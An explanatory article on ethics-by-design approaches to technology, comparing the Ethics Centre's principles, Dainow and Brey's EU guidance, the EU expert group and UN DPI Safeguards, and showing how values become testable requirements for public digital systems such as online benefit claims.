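# Ethical-by-design principles for responsible technology and their use in public digital systems

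## What it means to design ethics into technology

Ethics by design is an approach to building technology in which developers treat moral values, such as privacy, fairness and accessibility, as requirements from the beginning. They write these values into the specification, use them to guide design decisions and test the finished product against them, much as they would for speed or reliability. Most writing about the approach concerns artificial intelligence (AI), but it applies equally to other technology, such as ticket machines. Governments have taken an interest because they now use public digital systems (software and digital infrastructure) to provide services, identify people and make decisions about them.

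Suppose a city plans an online application for housing support, and everyone involved agrees that it should be accessible. Accessibility is a principle, a general guide to right action that leaves open what to build. A design requirement states what a particular system must do in terms a tester can check, such as "An applicant must be able to complete the form using only a keyboard."

A published list of principles is not enough for ethics by design, since two teams can sign the same list and build quite different things. A research committee's ethics review examines a project plan once, usually before any building starts, and leaves the hundreds of smaller decisions that follow to the developers. An audit after deployment comes when the system already affects people and some faults are very hard to repair. For example, if officials want a readable account of how a system reached each decision,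 developers have to build logging into many of its parts, and an auditor who arrives a year later can read only the records that someone decided to keep. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021), a guidance note for researchers with European Union funding, describes the aim as preventing ethical problems during development so that nobody has to fix them later. In practice, the approach overlaps with reviews and audits, since the note also recommends an early ethical risk assessment and systems that outside auditors can examine.

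### Where the idea came from

Long before the term "ethics by design" came into use, philosophers working in computer ethics asked what programmers owe to the people their work affects. Since the early 1990s, according to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), researchers in value sensitive design have drawn on anthropology, philosophy and software engineering to bring values into technical work. The term is modelled on "privacy by design", the practice of building data protection into a system from the outset, and ethics by design may simply be a generalisation of that practice.

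The newer term, "ethics by design", started to gain traction around 2018, according to Jansen, Henschke and colleagues (2021) in *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. Two papers in the same conference proceedings that year gave it different meanings. *Ethics by Design* (Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues, 2018) used it to mean giving machines the ability to reason about the ethics of their own decisions, so that the AI system becomes "the ethical agent itself". *Towards an "Ethics by Design" Methodology for AI Research Projects* (d'Aquin, Troullinou and colleagues, 2018) used it to mean a way for people to run a project. D'Aquin and colleagues argued that AI researchers lack the training to foresee the ethical problems their work will raise, so a project needs a wider set of skills from its first day. Jansen and colleagues adopt this second meaning, as do Dainow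 and Brey. A welfare office that checks a fraud-detection model for bias before launch is practising ethics by design in this second sense, even though the model cannot reason about ethics.

Politicians took up the phrase quickly. In February 2019 the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions. It declared that any AI model deployed "should have ethics by design". Parliament later requested a legal framework that would lead to AI systems with the Union's ethical principles built in. It remained unclear what developers would have to do in practice.

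Two EU-funded research projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, tried to work out what it means to design ethics into technology. SHERPA's researchers wrote guidelines for developers in 2019. SIENNA's researchers developed these into a fuller method and also offered a general version for every field of technology. Dainow and Brey based their note of November 2021 on both projects. A panel of experts drafted the note at the European Commission's request, but according to a disclaimer on its second page, it is not official EU guidance, and applicants for Horizon Europe research funding do not have to follow it. Jansen and colleagues, who were promoting ethics by design, admitted in 2021 that few actual use cases existed. Later proposals include AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024), which extends the process past design into implementation and monitoring and adds a checklist.

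### Can a design carry a value?

All of this work assumes that a design can favour some values over others before anyone has used it. If developers build an app to collect users' personal details and pass them on without asking, people lose privacy whether they open it every morning to find a bus or only once. Unlike many effects of technology, this loss hardly depends on who uses the app or where.

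The neutrality thesis opposes this view, holding that artefacts are neither good nor bad and that only people's uses of them can be. Its fullest defence comes from the philosopher Joseph Pitt, whose 2014 argument Miller reconstructs in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* If artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, the argument goes, people could find them by looking. They can't, so either the values are absent or talk of them is trivial. Pitt's test case is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. The political theorist Langdon Winner had claimed that the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses and the Black New Yorkers who relied on them, though historians dispute the story. Pitt finds one number on the blueprint for the clearance and another for the depth of the roadbed, and he asks on what grounds anyone identifies the first as a human value and the second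 as a measurement.

Miller replies that embedded values often work because nobody notices them, and he offers a way to detect them. On his test, an artefact embodies a value if its function is tied to that value, if it needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. The last condition makes the test hard to apply to public systems, because their designers can nearly always offer a second justification. For example, the bars that divide some city benches into single seats stop homeless people from lying down, but a council can answer that they help older people to stand up. If that counts as a reasonable justification, the test is inconclusive.

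A better answer comes from Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, who finds Miller's replies to Pitt unconvincing but still rejects neutrality. Heyndels argues that Pitt's blueprint argument succeeds by describing the bridge as a purely physical object. But people make bridges for a purpose, and a description that leaves out this function leaves out what makes the object a bridge. Biologists and social scientists routinely identify functions by observation. If observers can identify what an artefact is for, they can also identify values in it, and Heyndels counts harmful functions that no designer intended as well as the intended ones. He also points out that because Pitt claims artefacts *cannot* embody values, a single counterexample refutes him, and his critics can accept that a hammer is neutral. A sea dike is one such counterexample, because protecting people from floods is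 both its function and the value it serves.

A single example, such as a sea dike, may settle for philosophers whether technology can embody values, but it does not help an official judge whether a particular design will make a difference. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) gives the most useful formulation for that purpose. Defenders of neutrality say that a technology becomes linked to a value only in use. To refute them, a critic has to show that the design itself gives good reason to expect effects in line with the value once people use the technology. This turns a metaphysical dispute into a question about likelihood, which evidence can answer for each system. It also gives ethics by design a more modest and defensible aim. Developers who plan for privacy make it more likely, but no design can guarantee it in every setting.

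### How far users decide what a thing is for

The claim that users decide what a thing is for, whatever its designers intend, is related to the neutrality thesis but harder to dismiss. The philosopher Nolen Gertz uses a fork as an example. A small child may throw it, chew it or drum with it before learning to eat with it, and Gertz holds that the fork has no purpose until somebody uses it. If he is right, a designer who tries to build in a good purpose is wasting effort.

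Beard and Longstaff, in *Ethical by Design*, a set of principles from the Ethics Centre in Australia, look for a position between the designer's intention and the user's choice. They dismiss value neutrality as a myth, yet they accept much of what Gertz says about purpose. The idea of an affordance lets them hold both views. An affordance is an action that an object's features make natural for a particular kind of user. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term in the 1970s, and design theorists later borrowed it. In the example from *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), a chair affords sitting because of its shape and stability together with human bodies and habits, so the affordance belongs to the relation between chair and sitter. Affordances can matter morally even if objects have no intentions.

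Affordances also vary in strength. Beard and Longstaff use a six-part scale from Jenny Davis and James Chouinard, who name its grades with verbs best read as figures of speech. A car "allows" a range of speeds without favouring any. A doorbell "requests" a ring, though a visitor can still knock, and a chair with lumbar support "encourages" good posture. Tiny, well-hidden text "discourages" people from unsubscribing from a mailing list. At the strict end, a cash machine "demands" a PIN before giving access to an account, and a password screen "refuses" everyone without the password.

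Beard and Longstaff divide the life of an artefact into three stages. At the proposal stage, designers decide what problem they want to solve and build functions and features to solve it. At the mediation stage, a user encounters those features and works out what they make possible. At the purposing stage, the user acts, either as the designers hoped or for another purpose that the design allows. For example, a bench maker proposes a seat, but somebody with nowhere to sleep finds a long flat surface and uses it as a bed, unless the maker has added bars.

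Beard and Longstaff concede that designers cannot fully settle a technology's purpose in advance, and that their good intentions count only so far as they have turned them into features. They go too far when they call purpose independent of the designer's intention, because they add almost at once that it emerges from the relationship between designer, user and artefact. The concession also conflicts with one of their own principles, that designers should anticipate all possible uses, which nobody can do if some purposes emerge only in use. But designers still influence which actions are possible and how much effort each one takes, which is enough for ethics by design. Tight control also has drawbacks. A speed bump, for example, slows ambulances as well as reckless drivers.

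### Why public digital systems are a hard case

The three stages suit a consumer product, which the buyer can adapt, ignore or return. Someone who needs housing support has no other office to apply to. The European Parliament touched on this in 2019 when it asked the Commission to respect citizens' right to "an offline life" and to protect people from discrimination when nobody holds data on them. Without an offline route, a person who cannot use the online form goes without support rather than finding another use for the form. Often the affected person never uses the system. A caseworker reads the score and decides how to act on it, so the caseworker is free to repurpose the system while the applicant bears the consequences.

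Errors also have more serious consequences when a state makes them. A shop's software that misjudges a customer produces a poor recommendation, but a tax or benefits office that relies on a wrong result can use its legal powers to stop a payment or demand money back, and the person affected has to prove the mistake. Dainow and Brey make requirements stricter when the stakes are higher. Software that approves loans must be able to explain each decision in terms a human can read, while software that manages appointments has less to explain. Appointment software in a welfare office may also need to meet the stricter requirement if claimants lose money for missing an appointment.

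Public bodies buy most of their systems from vendors, so the proposal stage is split between two organisations. The agency knows the system's purpose and the people it serves, while the company chooses the features, often for many customers at once. Beard and Longstaff warn that when developers work in small separate teams, everyone can assume that someone else is looking after the ethics. Contracting the work out probably makes this more likely, and developers may never hear about a value that the contract leaves out.

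### From a principle to a better outcome

An ethical principle can benefit people only after several steps. A public body adopts it, and someone turns it into design requirements for a particular system. Officials put the requirements into a contract or development plan, developers build features to meet them, and testers check the result. Staff and residents then use the system, and some end up better off, some worse off and some much as they were. Dainow and Brey's five-layer model covers the early steps, from principles through requirements and development tasks to working methods and individual tools. Any step can go wrong, and the difference between the principles an organisation has adopted and what its contracts, code and procedures do is called the implementation gap.

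Evidence of success can come from different points on this route, and the kinds are easy to confuse. Dainow and Brey, for instance, require that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. If a city with a chatbot shows that its team discussed this requirement and signed the checklist, it has shown that the team followed a procedure. If it shows that the chatbot now carries a label, it has shown that the design changed. The city can find out whether residents are better off only by studying them. The label may well fail to inform them because, as Dainow and Brey observe, people who do not know the word "chatbot" can take a labelled one for a human being. Training figures are even less direct evidence of benefit to residents. Jansen and colleagues report that SHERPA held two courses on ethics by design in October 2021, for which 72 and 68 people registered and 39 and 31 attended.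 These figures do not establish whether anyone who attended later built something differently.

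## What the main sets of principles require

Designing ethics into a system must start from a list of values, and many organisations have published one. The Ethics Centre wrote its principles for designers of every kind of technology. Dainow and Brey's six values and the seven requirements of a European Commission expert group cover AI. The United Nations (UN) has a framework for the digital infrastructure that whole societies depend on. The lists overlap, but a specification based on one would contain different requirements from a specification based on another.

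### The Ethics Centre's principles

Beard and Longstaff begin with a governing principle, "ought before can", followed by seven more specific ones. Designers must ask why anyone would want a thing before they ask whether they can build it. Before inviting bids for an online form, a housing office that followed this principle would consider whether extra caseworkers would help applicants more. Beard and Longstaff also hold that ethical principles override every other concern, so neither novelty nor profit excuses a breach.

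Non-instrumentalism forbids designers from treating people as mere parts of a system. Beard and Longstaff apply it to reCAPTCHA, the test websites use to tell people from software. Visitors typed hard-to-read words to pass it, and most did not know their answers were training AI. The operator could have told them and let them opt out of the training while still taking the test. The principle also rules out manipulation and can restrict choice, since a platform should not let people sell themselves into slavery even if they want to.

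Self-determination requires designers to maximise the freedom of everyone a design affects, including people who never chose to use it. In 2016 the phone game Pokémon Go sent crowds of players to real landmarks and sometimes onto private property. Property owners who wanted to be left out had to supply proof of ownership, photographs and the site's latitude and longitude. Beard and Longstaff suggest that the company should have sought permission first. They accept nudges, design choices that steer people's decisions, as long as these benefit the person nudged and not just the designer or owner. The principle does not settle whether a state may compel citizens to use a technology, a question Beard and Longstaff leave to political philosophy in a footnote. This matters for public systems because a claimant who can apply only online is compelled to use the technology.

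The principle of responsibility requires designers to anticipate all possible uses, though Beard and Longstaff excuse harms that nobody could have foreseen. They also allow designers to release something that people can misuse, such as a hammer, if the benefits outweigh the foreseeable harms and the designers have taken all reasonable steps to prevent them. The duties after release are more useful to a public body. Designers must correct unexpected harms quickly, by update or recall. If they can no longer do so, they must hand that job to someone capable or else warn users that nobody is doing it. A council whose supplier might go bankrupt would want a written agreement on the handover.

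Net benefit means doing more good than harm and then reducing the remaining harm, even if that somewhat reduces the benefit. The benefits can be to wellbeing, freedom, human rights, access to basic needs or the environment, among others. Designers need to measure harm as well as success. For example, an office that tracks only how fast it processes claims will not notice how many eligible people gave up halfway through the form.

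Fairness means treating like cases alike and different cases differently, and justifying every difference in treatment. Beard and Longstaff include a right to complain and get an impartial hearing, and say that whoever benefits from a technology should bear the ethical risks it creates. Few fraud-detection systems would meet this last requirement, because the treasury keeps the savings while errors harm honest claimants.

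Accessibility starts from the assumption that everyone has an equal right to use a technology, and designers may not dismiss anyone as an "edge case". Beard and Longstaff give the example of the French company Carmat's artificial heart, which fits 86% of men but only 20% of women. Where designers cannot avoid such a gap, they must keep working to close it.

Under the last principle, purpose, designers must solve a real problem and tell users what the product cannot do. If no version of the product can work reasonably well without breaking another principle, they should build it only as a test model.

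Beard and Longstaff apply the principles to every element of a technology, and a single feature that fails them makes the whole technology ethically unsatisfactory. Read literally, this means that one inaccessible page would make an entire benefits website unsatisfactory.

### The burden of proof

Beard and Longstaff decline to turn their principles into detailed rules. They fear that rules would produce a culture of compliance, and they think designers know better than ethicists how to build a safeguard into a particular product. In return, designers carry the burden of proof. They have to demonstrate how they have put each principle into effect, and the demonstration must meet four standards:

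- **Understandable:** a reasonable, independent and informed person can follow it.
- **Assurable:** a third party can check it and vouch for it.
- **Accessible:** anyone with an interest in the artefact's use and effects can obtain it.
- **Complete:** it covers all the relevant principles.

Designers may argue that a principle does not apply or that a solution is impossible, but they then have to answer "if not, why not, and what else?" Suppose the housing office cannot offer its form in sign language by the launch date. It would have to admit this, explain that the contractor needs four more months, and show that deaf applicants can meanwhile book an interpreter. "What else?" matters most because an organisation can nearly always find a reason for an exception, but an alternative costs money and leaves evidence that others can check.

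Beard and Longstaff present as a goal an assurance process in which an independent body checks the designers' evidence and marks approved products before they reach the market. They do not settle who may reject a poor demonstration or what happens after a rejection. Unless a buyer, regulator or court can refuse a weak demonstration, designers carry the burden of proof only if they choose to.

### The 2026 version for AI

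In May 2026 the Ethics Centre published a version for AI by the ethicist Aubrey Blanche, one of its directors. According to the Centre's *Introducing Ethical by Design* (2026), the core principles are unchanged, and Blanche pairs each one with practical actions. The Centre counts seven principles in the original and eight in the new version. The extra one is probably "ought before can". Beard and Longstaff listed it separately as their governing principle, and it is now the framework's central question.

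The changes are in how the principles apply. The Ethics Centre's *The question AI can't answer for us* (2026) names three newer concerns: the environmental cost of training and running models, the hidden labour of people who label data and moderate content, and the risks of synthetic content such as deepfakes. The 2018 text already contained the beginnings of all three. It included the environment among the goods designers should weigh, and it required honesty about what a product is. The concern about data labour extends the reCAPTCHA example from website visitors to paid workers.

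In Conffab's *Beyond Silicon Valley*, a recording of one of her talks, Blanche says that labelling firms attract people with high initial rates and then lower the pay as workers come to depend on it. Tasks appear in a queue and vanish if nobody takes them. Workers who miss some get lower priority for the better-paid ones, so people stay at their computers through the night. Blanche calls this a design choice and advises organisations that commission AI to ask their suppliers about pay and breaks. A public body could ask its vendors the same questions.

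AI also makes the principle of responsibility harder to apply. The Ethics Centre acknowledges that AI systems produce outputs their designers do not intend and cannot fully explain. If designers are not to blame for what they could not foresee, the makers of an unpredictable system might escape blame for nearly everything it does. But they can foresee that it will sometimes go wrong, even if they can't predict where. The duty to watch for harm and correct it after release therefore matters more for AI than for the products Beard and Longstaff mostly had in mind.

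### The European and UN lists

Dainow and Brey's six values are human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability and oversight. The requirements attached to each come closer to a specification than anything in the Ethics Centre's framework:

- **Human agency:** An AI system may make recommendations, but a human must make the final decision on any important personal, moral or political matter. Developers must also avoid creating addiction to the system.
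- **Privacy and data governance:** Where relevant, people must be able to withdraw consent to the use of their data, and auditors must be able to examine how the system acquires, stores and processes data.
- **Fairness:** Developers must avoid bias in the data, the model and the algorithm. As far as possible, people with different abilities should get the same functions and benefits.
- **Well-being:** The system should not harm people's health, and developers should consider the environmental effects of its supply chain as well as its effects on democratic debate.
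- **Transparency:** Developers must record their ethical decisions, such as how they removed bias from a dataset, so that others can reconstruct them later.
- **Accountability and oversight:** Plans for dealing with harm must be ready on the day of deployment, and independent third parties must be able to audit the system.

Under the human agency requirement, software in a housing office could sort applications by urgency, but a person would have to make the final decision on each one. This requirement has no exceptions, but developers can forgo the general requirement for human oversight if they give compelling reasons. A vendor might try to use that exception to let software make final decisions, so a public body that adopts both requirements should state that the human agency requirement prevails.

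Dainow and Brey took the wording of their values from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which published seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019. These are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The two lists differ mainly on robustness, which covers resistance to attack, accuracy and safe behaviour when something fails. Dainow and Brey put safety under well-being and give robustness no separate heading. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* of international principles cites recital 27 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, in which legislators recall the seven requirements and describe them as non-binding. Some of the Act's binding articles set similar requirements for high-risk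 systems, including on human oversight and accuracy.

The UN framework, Universal DPI Safeguards, dates from September 2024. It covers digital public infrastructure (DPI), meaning society-wide systems that governments provide alone or with private partners, such as a national digital identity. Nine of its 18 principles are foundational, including "do no harm", "do not exclude", upholding the rule of law, and effective remedy and redress. The other nine are operational, including data privacy by design, inclusive governance and financial viability. Financial concerns hardly appear in the other lists, although an identity system that runs out of money can exclude people just as a badly designed one can.

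The UN framework links the principles to 13 risks, five stages in a system's life and about 300 recommended processes and practices, which it divides among governments, regulators, donors, technology providers and advocates. One process for the earliest stage puts "ought before can" into practice. Officials compare the inclusiveness, scale, cost and unintended consequences of the proposed infrastructure with those of other policies, and consult the infrastructure's future users about the choice. The framework also recommends strategic litigation when a system fails marginalised communities, which is unusual advice in a guide whose main audiences include governments. CADE's *Applications open for 2026–2027 DPI Safeguards Working Groups* describes a ten-month UN effort to translate the principles into guidance for countries.

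| Set of principles | What it adds | What it leaves out or open |
|---|---|---|
| Beard and Longstaff | A burden of proof on designers, for any technology | No separate principle for privacy |
| Dainow and Brey | A ban on final machine decisions in important personal matters | No separate heading for robustness; AI only |
| EU expert group | Technical robustness as a requirement in its own right | No separate heading for legitimate purpose |
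| Universal DPI Safeguards | Remedy, comparison with other policies, and tasks for named authorities | Practices are illustrations and not always the best available |

### Where the principles conflict

**Net benefit and the ban on using people as means.** Suppose a welfare office could recover a large sum by scanning every claimant's bank transactions for signs of fraud. The money would pay for more housing support, so the plan might well pass a test of net benefit. But it would treat thousands of honest people merely as a means of finding fraud. Beard and Longstaff handle such cases with the doctrine of double effect, under which a harm may be acceptable as a side effect of doing good. The designers must intend only the good outcome, the good must outweigh the harm, and they must have reduced the harm as far as they can. The means must not be wrong in themselves, and the harm must not be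 what produces the good. Mass scanning fails the last condition because the office finds fraud by invading privacy. A narrower check of declared incomes that sometimes delays an honest person's payment could pass, because the delay does not help find fraud.

Beard and Longstaff also propose a hierarchy of values in which designers may never trade something of intrinsic value, such as a person's dignity, for something merely useful, such as money. This rule works well against a vendor who wants to save on server costs, but much less well in government, where the money often pays for something of intrinsic value to somebody else. The welfare office can describe its choice as one between claimants' privacy and the safety of homeless families, and the hierarchy does not rank one person's dignity against another's.

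**Like treatment and equal burden.** Suppose the office investigates every claimant whose fraud score exceeds 70. Everyone faces the same threshold, so like cases seem to get like treatment. But if honest single parents tend to score higher than other honest claimants, perhaps because their incomes change more often, they will be investigated needlessly more often. The office could even out the burden by raising the threshold for single parents to 80, but then it would treat a single parent and another claimant who both score 75 differently. The principle "treat like cases alike" doesn't settle which policy is fair, because people can disagree about whether those two claimants are alike.

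Beard and Longstaff describe the same difficulty in COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. They report that it was about 60% accurate regardless of race, but that its errors tended to overstate the risk for Black people and understate it for white people. When groups differ in their recorded rates of reoffending, one score generally cannot equalise both its accuracy and its rates of each kind of error across them. Somebody has to choose which to equalise, and either choice can be described as fair.

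**Accessibility and data minimisation.** Data minimisation means collecting no more personal data than a task requires. Universal DPI Safeguards' *O6 Respond to gender, ability or age* states that infrastructure should not create new barriers for people who already face them. To check this, an office needs to know who is dropping out, which can mean asking about disability, ethnicity or age. Universal DPI Safeguards' *F3.5 Implement affirmative design measures* goes further and recommends that systems accurately represent the identities of ethnic, religious, gender and other minorities. Accurate records can help a minority get services that suit it, but a later government hostile to that minority could use them to identify its members.

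Designers can ease this conflict more often than the other two. A form can ask whether an applicant needs large print without asking for a diagnosis. Researchers can use a separate group of volunteers to study who drops out, and keep their answers out of case files. Some of the conflict will remain, because a small volunteer study may miss the people who distrust the office most.

### Whether any principle comes first

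None of the four lists fully ranks its principles. Beard and Longstaff come closest. They place ethics above commercial and technical aims, and they let designers pursue effectiveness and efficiency only within the limits set by the other principles. Net benefit is limited in the same way, so no amount of good excuses breaching another principle. They don't rank the remaining principles, and designers must satisfy them all. This is coherent until two of them conflict, and then the only option is not to build the system. Sometimes that is the right answer, but if the old paper process did worse on both principles, abandoning the new system leaves people with the greater harm.

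Dainow and Brey also hold that a project should not proceed if it is inherently incompatible with their values. They accept that some values may matter more than others in a given project, or may be legally binding, as data protection is in Europe. The expert group treated its seven requirements as equally important and left developers to resolve tensions between them in context. The UN's labels "foundational" and "operational" are not enough to establish that "do not exclude" takes priority over "ensure data privacy by design", although the division suggests a ranking.

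Ranking the values in a fixed order would probably do more harm than good. If privacy always came before accessibility, a housing office could not ask who needs an interpreter, while the reverse order would let it justify collecting almost any personal data. Officials can still decide in advance which value to compromise in a particular system, and by how much, and publish the reason. This fits Beard and Longstaff's "why not, and what else?" better than a universal ranking would, and it makes it harder for a team to justify the cheapest option as the ethical one a week before launch.

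### What agreement on a principle is worth

Dainow and Brey defend their choice of six values by citing a broad international consensus. Critics of AI principles reply that people agree on the wording because agreeing commits them to so little. A mayor, a claimants' group and a software vendor can all sign a statement supporting fairness. The mayor may mean that every application goes through the same checks, the claimants' group that no neighbourhood faces more than its share of investigations, and the vendor that the model is equally accurate for everyone. They discover that they disagree when someone has to set the threshold for investigating an application.

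The lists partly support this objection. Beard and Longstaff treat the right to complain as part of fairness, whereas Dainow and Brey place the ability to dispute a system's activities under transparency, and the UN makes remedy a separate principle. A city that promised only "fairness" would therefore have to provide an appeals process under one list but not under another. The consensus is also less independent than it looks, because many of these documents borrow from one another, as Dainow and Brey did from the expert group. They concede that the exact meaning of a value varies with the application and may be debatable, and they often let the organisation decide it. A vendor can then pick whichever meaning its product already satisfies.

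Beard and Longstaff reply that principles aim at consistency, not conformity. People with very different values can argue from "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you", even though it does not tell anyone how to want to be treated. Similarly, an office that has accepted "treat like cases alike" must point to a relevant difference when it gives two similar applicants different answers, and some differences, such as surname, are not relevant.

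This is a good defence of using principles to structure an argument, but it assumes that an argument takes place. Claimants cannot ask for the relevant difference if they never learn that a score exists, and caseworkers cannot supply it if they see only the score. The housing office would have to write a definition of fairness before the developers start work, specific enough for an applicant's lawyer or a tester to show that the system fails to meet it.

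## How a value becomes a design requirement

To write such a definition, the housing office needs a way to turn a word like "fairness" into something a developer can build and a tester can check. Some methods start from the people a system will affect and others from a ready-made list of values, but in all of them somebody has to decide what the value means for the system at hand.

### Starting from the people affected

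Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value sensitive design in the field of human-computer interaction. It involves three kinds of investigation, which *Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) treats as interdependent. In the conceptual investigation, the team identifies who is affected, works out how each group could gain or lose, and defines the values at stake. In the empirical investigation, it uses interviews, surveys or prototypes to learn how those people experience the technology. In the technical investigation, it looks for features that support the values, such as encryption for security.

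A team may have to revisit one investigation because of what it finds in another. For example, it might define privacy as keeping data from outsiders, then learn from interviews that many claimants share a phone with relatives. It would have to revise the definition, and then reconsider its plan to announce decisions by text message.

Friedman's method also separates direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. Passengers use apps that show when the next bus will arrive, for example, but one project that Winkler and Spiekermann reviewed studied what bus drivers thought of such tools. In a housing office, the caseworker is often the direct user, while the claimant and the landlord waiting for rent are indirect stakeholders whom a team would miss if it interviewed only users.

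Design teams still need to examine the values that stakeholders state. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) notes that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or age, but that this does not make discrimination morally valuable. He wants teams to discuss whether each stated value has good reasons behind it and to stay open to values that nobody mentioned. This is sensible advice, but value sensitive design has no rule for distinguishing moral values from strong preferences, and critics have complained about this for years.

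### From values to norms to requirements

Van de Poel's own contribution is the values hierarchy, a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Norms express what respecting a value means in a particular setting. Delft Design for Values (2018) reports that he illustrated the hierarchy with a chicken farm. Concern for the hens' welfare might lead to a norm that each bird has room to move, and then to a minimum floor area per bird. Each norm should be a fitting response to the value, and the norms together should be enough to respect it fully, so floor area alone would not be enough if the hens had nowhere to nest.

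Designers can also work upwards, by taking an existing requirement and asking which norm or value it serves. An office that inherits an old claims system could do this with every field on the form. If nobody can connect a compulsory question about nationality to any norm or value, the office can probably remove it.

The hierarchy sometimes helps resolve conflicts between values too. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* reports a December 2020 lecture in which van de Poel used the example of the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet in the Netherlands. The original plan was to close it off with a dam for safety, but fishermen, water sports enthusiasts and environmental groups objected because the saltwater ecosystem would disappear. Safety required keeping the water out only during storms, so engineers were able to design a barrier that closes only in severe weather.

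Van de Poel calls this strategy innovation, and he describes three others for conflicts between values. Designers can score every option on a common scale and choose the best. They can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets every minimum. Or they can respecify a value by looking for another adequate set of requirements for it that doesn't conflict with the other values. A housing office will use the last two more often, since it rarely has the budget for innovation.

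### The European method and its 63 tasks

Dainow and Brey start from their fixed list of six values. Their method has five steps:

1. **Assessment:** The team compares the system's objectives with the values and reconsiders any objective that violates one.
2. **Instantiation:** It restates the values as characteristics that this system should have.
3. **Mapping:** It turns the characteristics into particular features, data structures and working procedures.
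4. **Application:** It decides at which point in its usual way of working it will deal with each requirement.
5. **Implementation:** It does the work.

The fourth step exists because some software teams plan everything in advance and others build in short repeated cycles. Dainow and Brey therefore describe six generic phases, which a team can match to its own routine, reorder or repeat. They attach 63 numbered tasks to these phases. Their example follows the requirement that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and the table applies this requirement to a chatbot.

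| Phase | Number of tasks | What the team does about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of objectives | 2 | Checks that the chatbot's purpose does not depend on deceiving anyone |
| Specification of requirements | 5 | Requires a way of informing users, and an interface that nobody could mistake for a person |
| High-level design | 21 | Reviews every planned feature for its potential to mislead, and designs the notice |
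| Data collection and preparation | 6 | Nothing specific to this requirement |
| Detailed design and development | 21 | Builds the notice |
| Testing and evaluation | 8 | Checks that the notice works, and finds out whether users understand it |

The final check is the most valuable because people can misunderstand even a labelled chatbot. If they do, Dainow and Brey want the team to treat the failure as seriously as a bug and keep working until the system meets the requirement.

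Two thirds of the tasks fall in the two design phases, and only two concern objectives. This makes sense for a research project that already has funding. A public body still deciding whether to build anything would find little help in the list beyond the advice to consult outside stakeholders early and to abandon a project whose aim is fundamentally incompatible with the values.

### The IEEE 7000 standard

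The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, published IEEE 7000 in 2021. The International Organization for Standardization later adopted it as 24748-7000. The standard sets out five processes, each of which produces documents.

An organisation first describes how the system will operate and whom it will affect. It then elicits stakeholders' values and ranks them. It uses the ranked values to derive what the standard calls ethical value requirements, and uses those to derive the requirements for the system itself. AI4People adds that the ethical value requirements draw on existing legal principles as well as people's own concerns. In the fourth process, the team assesses the risk that the design will fail to uphold a value and chooses controls to reduce that risk. The fifth, transparency management, runs alongside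 the others and governs what the organisation tells people about the work.

The central output is a value register, which records the values, the decisions about them and their links to requirements. If a budget officer asks in three years why the benefits system stores so much about each decision, someone can use the register to trace the storage requirement back to the claimants who said they could never find out what had gone wrong. *Value-sensitive Action Design Research* proposes a similar tool, a log of how values influenced each design decision. The log came out of a project on a digital service for people experiencing homelessness.

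IEEE 7000 lets the organisation choose its values, whereas Dainow and Brey fix the values and suggest the tasks. This freedom makes the standard easier to adapt to an unusual system. But an organisation could complete and fully document all five processes and still rank its own convenience above the interests of the people it serves.

### A worked example: contesting a benefits decision

Suppose the housing office moves its benefit claims online and uses software to recommend whether to grant, reduce or stop a payment. The office has promised that "people can contest a decision". In van de Poel's hierarchy, this promise is a norm, the level between values and design requirements. The values it serves are fairness and accountability. Designers can derive at least four more specific norms from what a claimant would need to contest a decision, and then derive requirements from each norm. The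 figures in the table are only illustrations.

| What the claimant needs | Design requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| To know what happened | Every notice gives the decision, the main reason, the data behind it and the last date for contesting it | At least 18 of 20 claimants who read a sample notice can explain what the office decided and how to contest it |
| A reliable record | For every decision, the system stores the input data, the software version, the recommendation and the caseworker's action | A tester picks 50 old decisions at random and reconstructs each one from the log alone |
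| An answer in time | Claimants have six weeks to contest; the office replies within four weeks, and payments continue until it does | Testers leave a trial case unanswered, and on day 29 it appears on a manager's list while the payments continue |
| Someone who can change the outcome | A reviewer who took no part in the decision can reverse it and restart payment without the vendor's help | A reviewer reverses a trial decision, and the next payment run includes the money |

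The requirements depend on one another because a reviewer needs both a log of how the decision was made and the power to change it. The software version matters because vendors update their products. If the office changed its model in February, a reviewer who reran a January claim in March could get a different answer from the one the claimant received. For this reason, Dainow and Brey recommend that a team be able to return to each earlier state of the system where possible.

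Much of the table has a counterpart among the 63 tasks. These include giving people a way to know when a system is making decisions about them, explaining which data it used, storing its decisions for human review, and giving staff a way to override them. But none of the tasks sets a time limit for answering a complaint. A team could complete the whole list and still build an appeals process that takes a year, by which time the claimant may have lost their flat.

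Some requirements also go beyond software. The reviewer's power to restart a payment depends on a job description and a budget rule as much as on a button, so a development team can't provide it alone.

### Where two competent teams would diverge

Before anyone can specify a value, they have to define it, and van de Poel uses privacy to show how much the definition affects the design. Some writers understand privacy as secrecy. A health app based on this view would collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a while. Others understand privacy as control, so their app would need an interface where users choose what to share with whom, and a database that records those choices. A third group holds that information should flow only where the norms of its setting allow, for example from patient to doctor but not to employer. Their developers would have to establish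 those norms before building them into the data flows. Each app would protect privacy under its own definition but would disappoint somebody who expected another.

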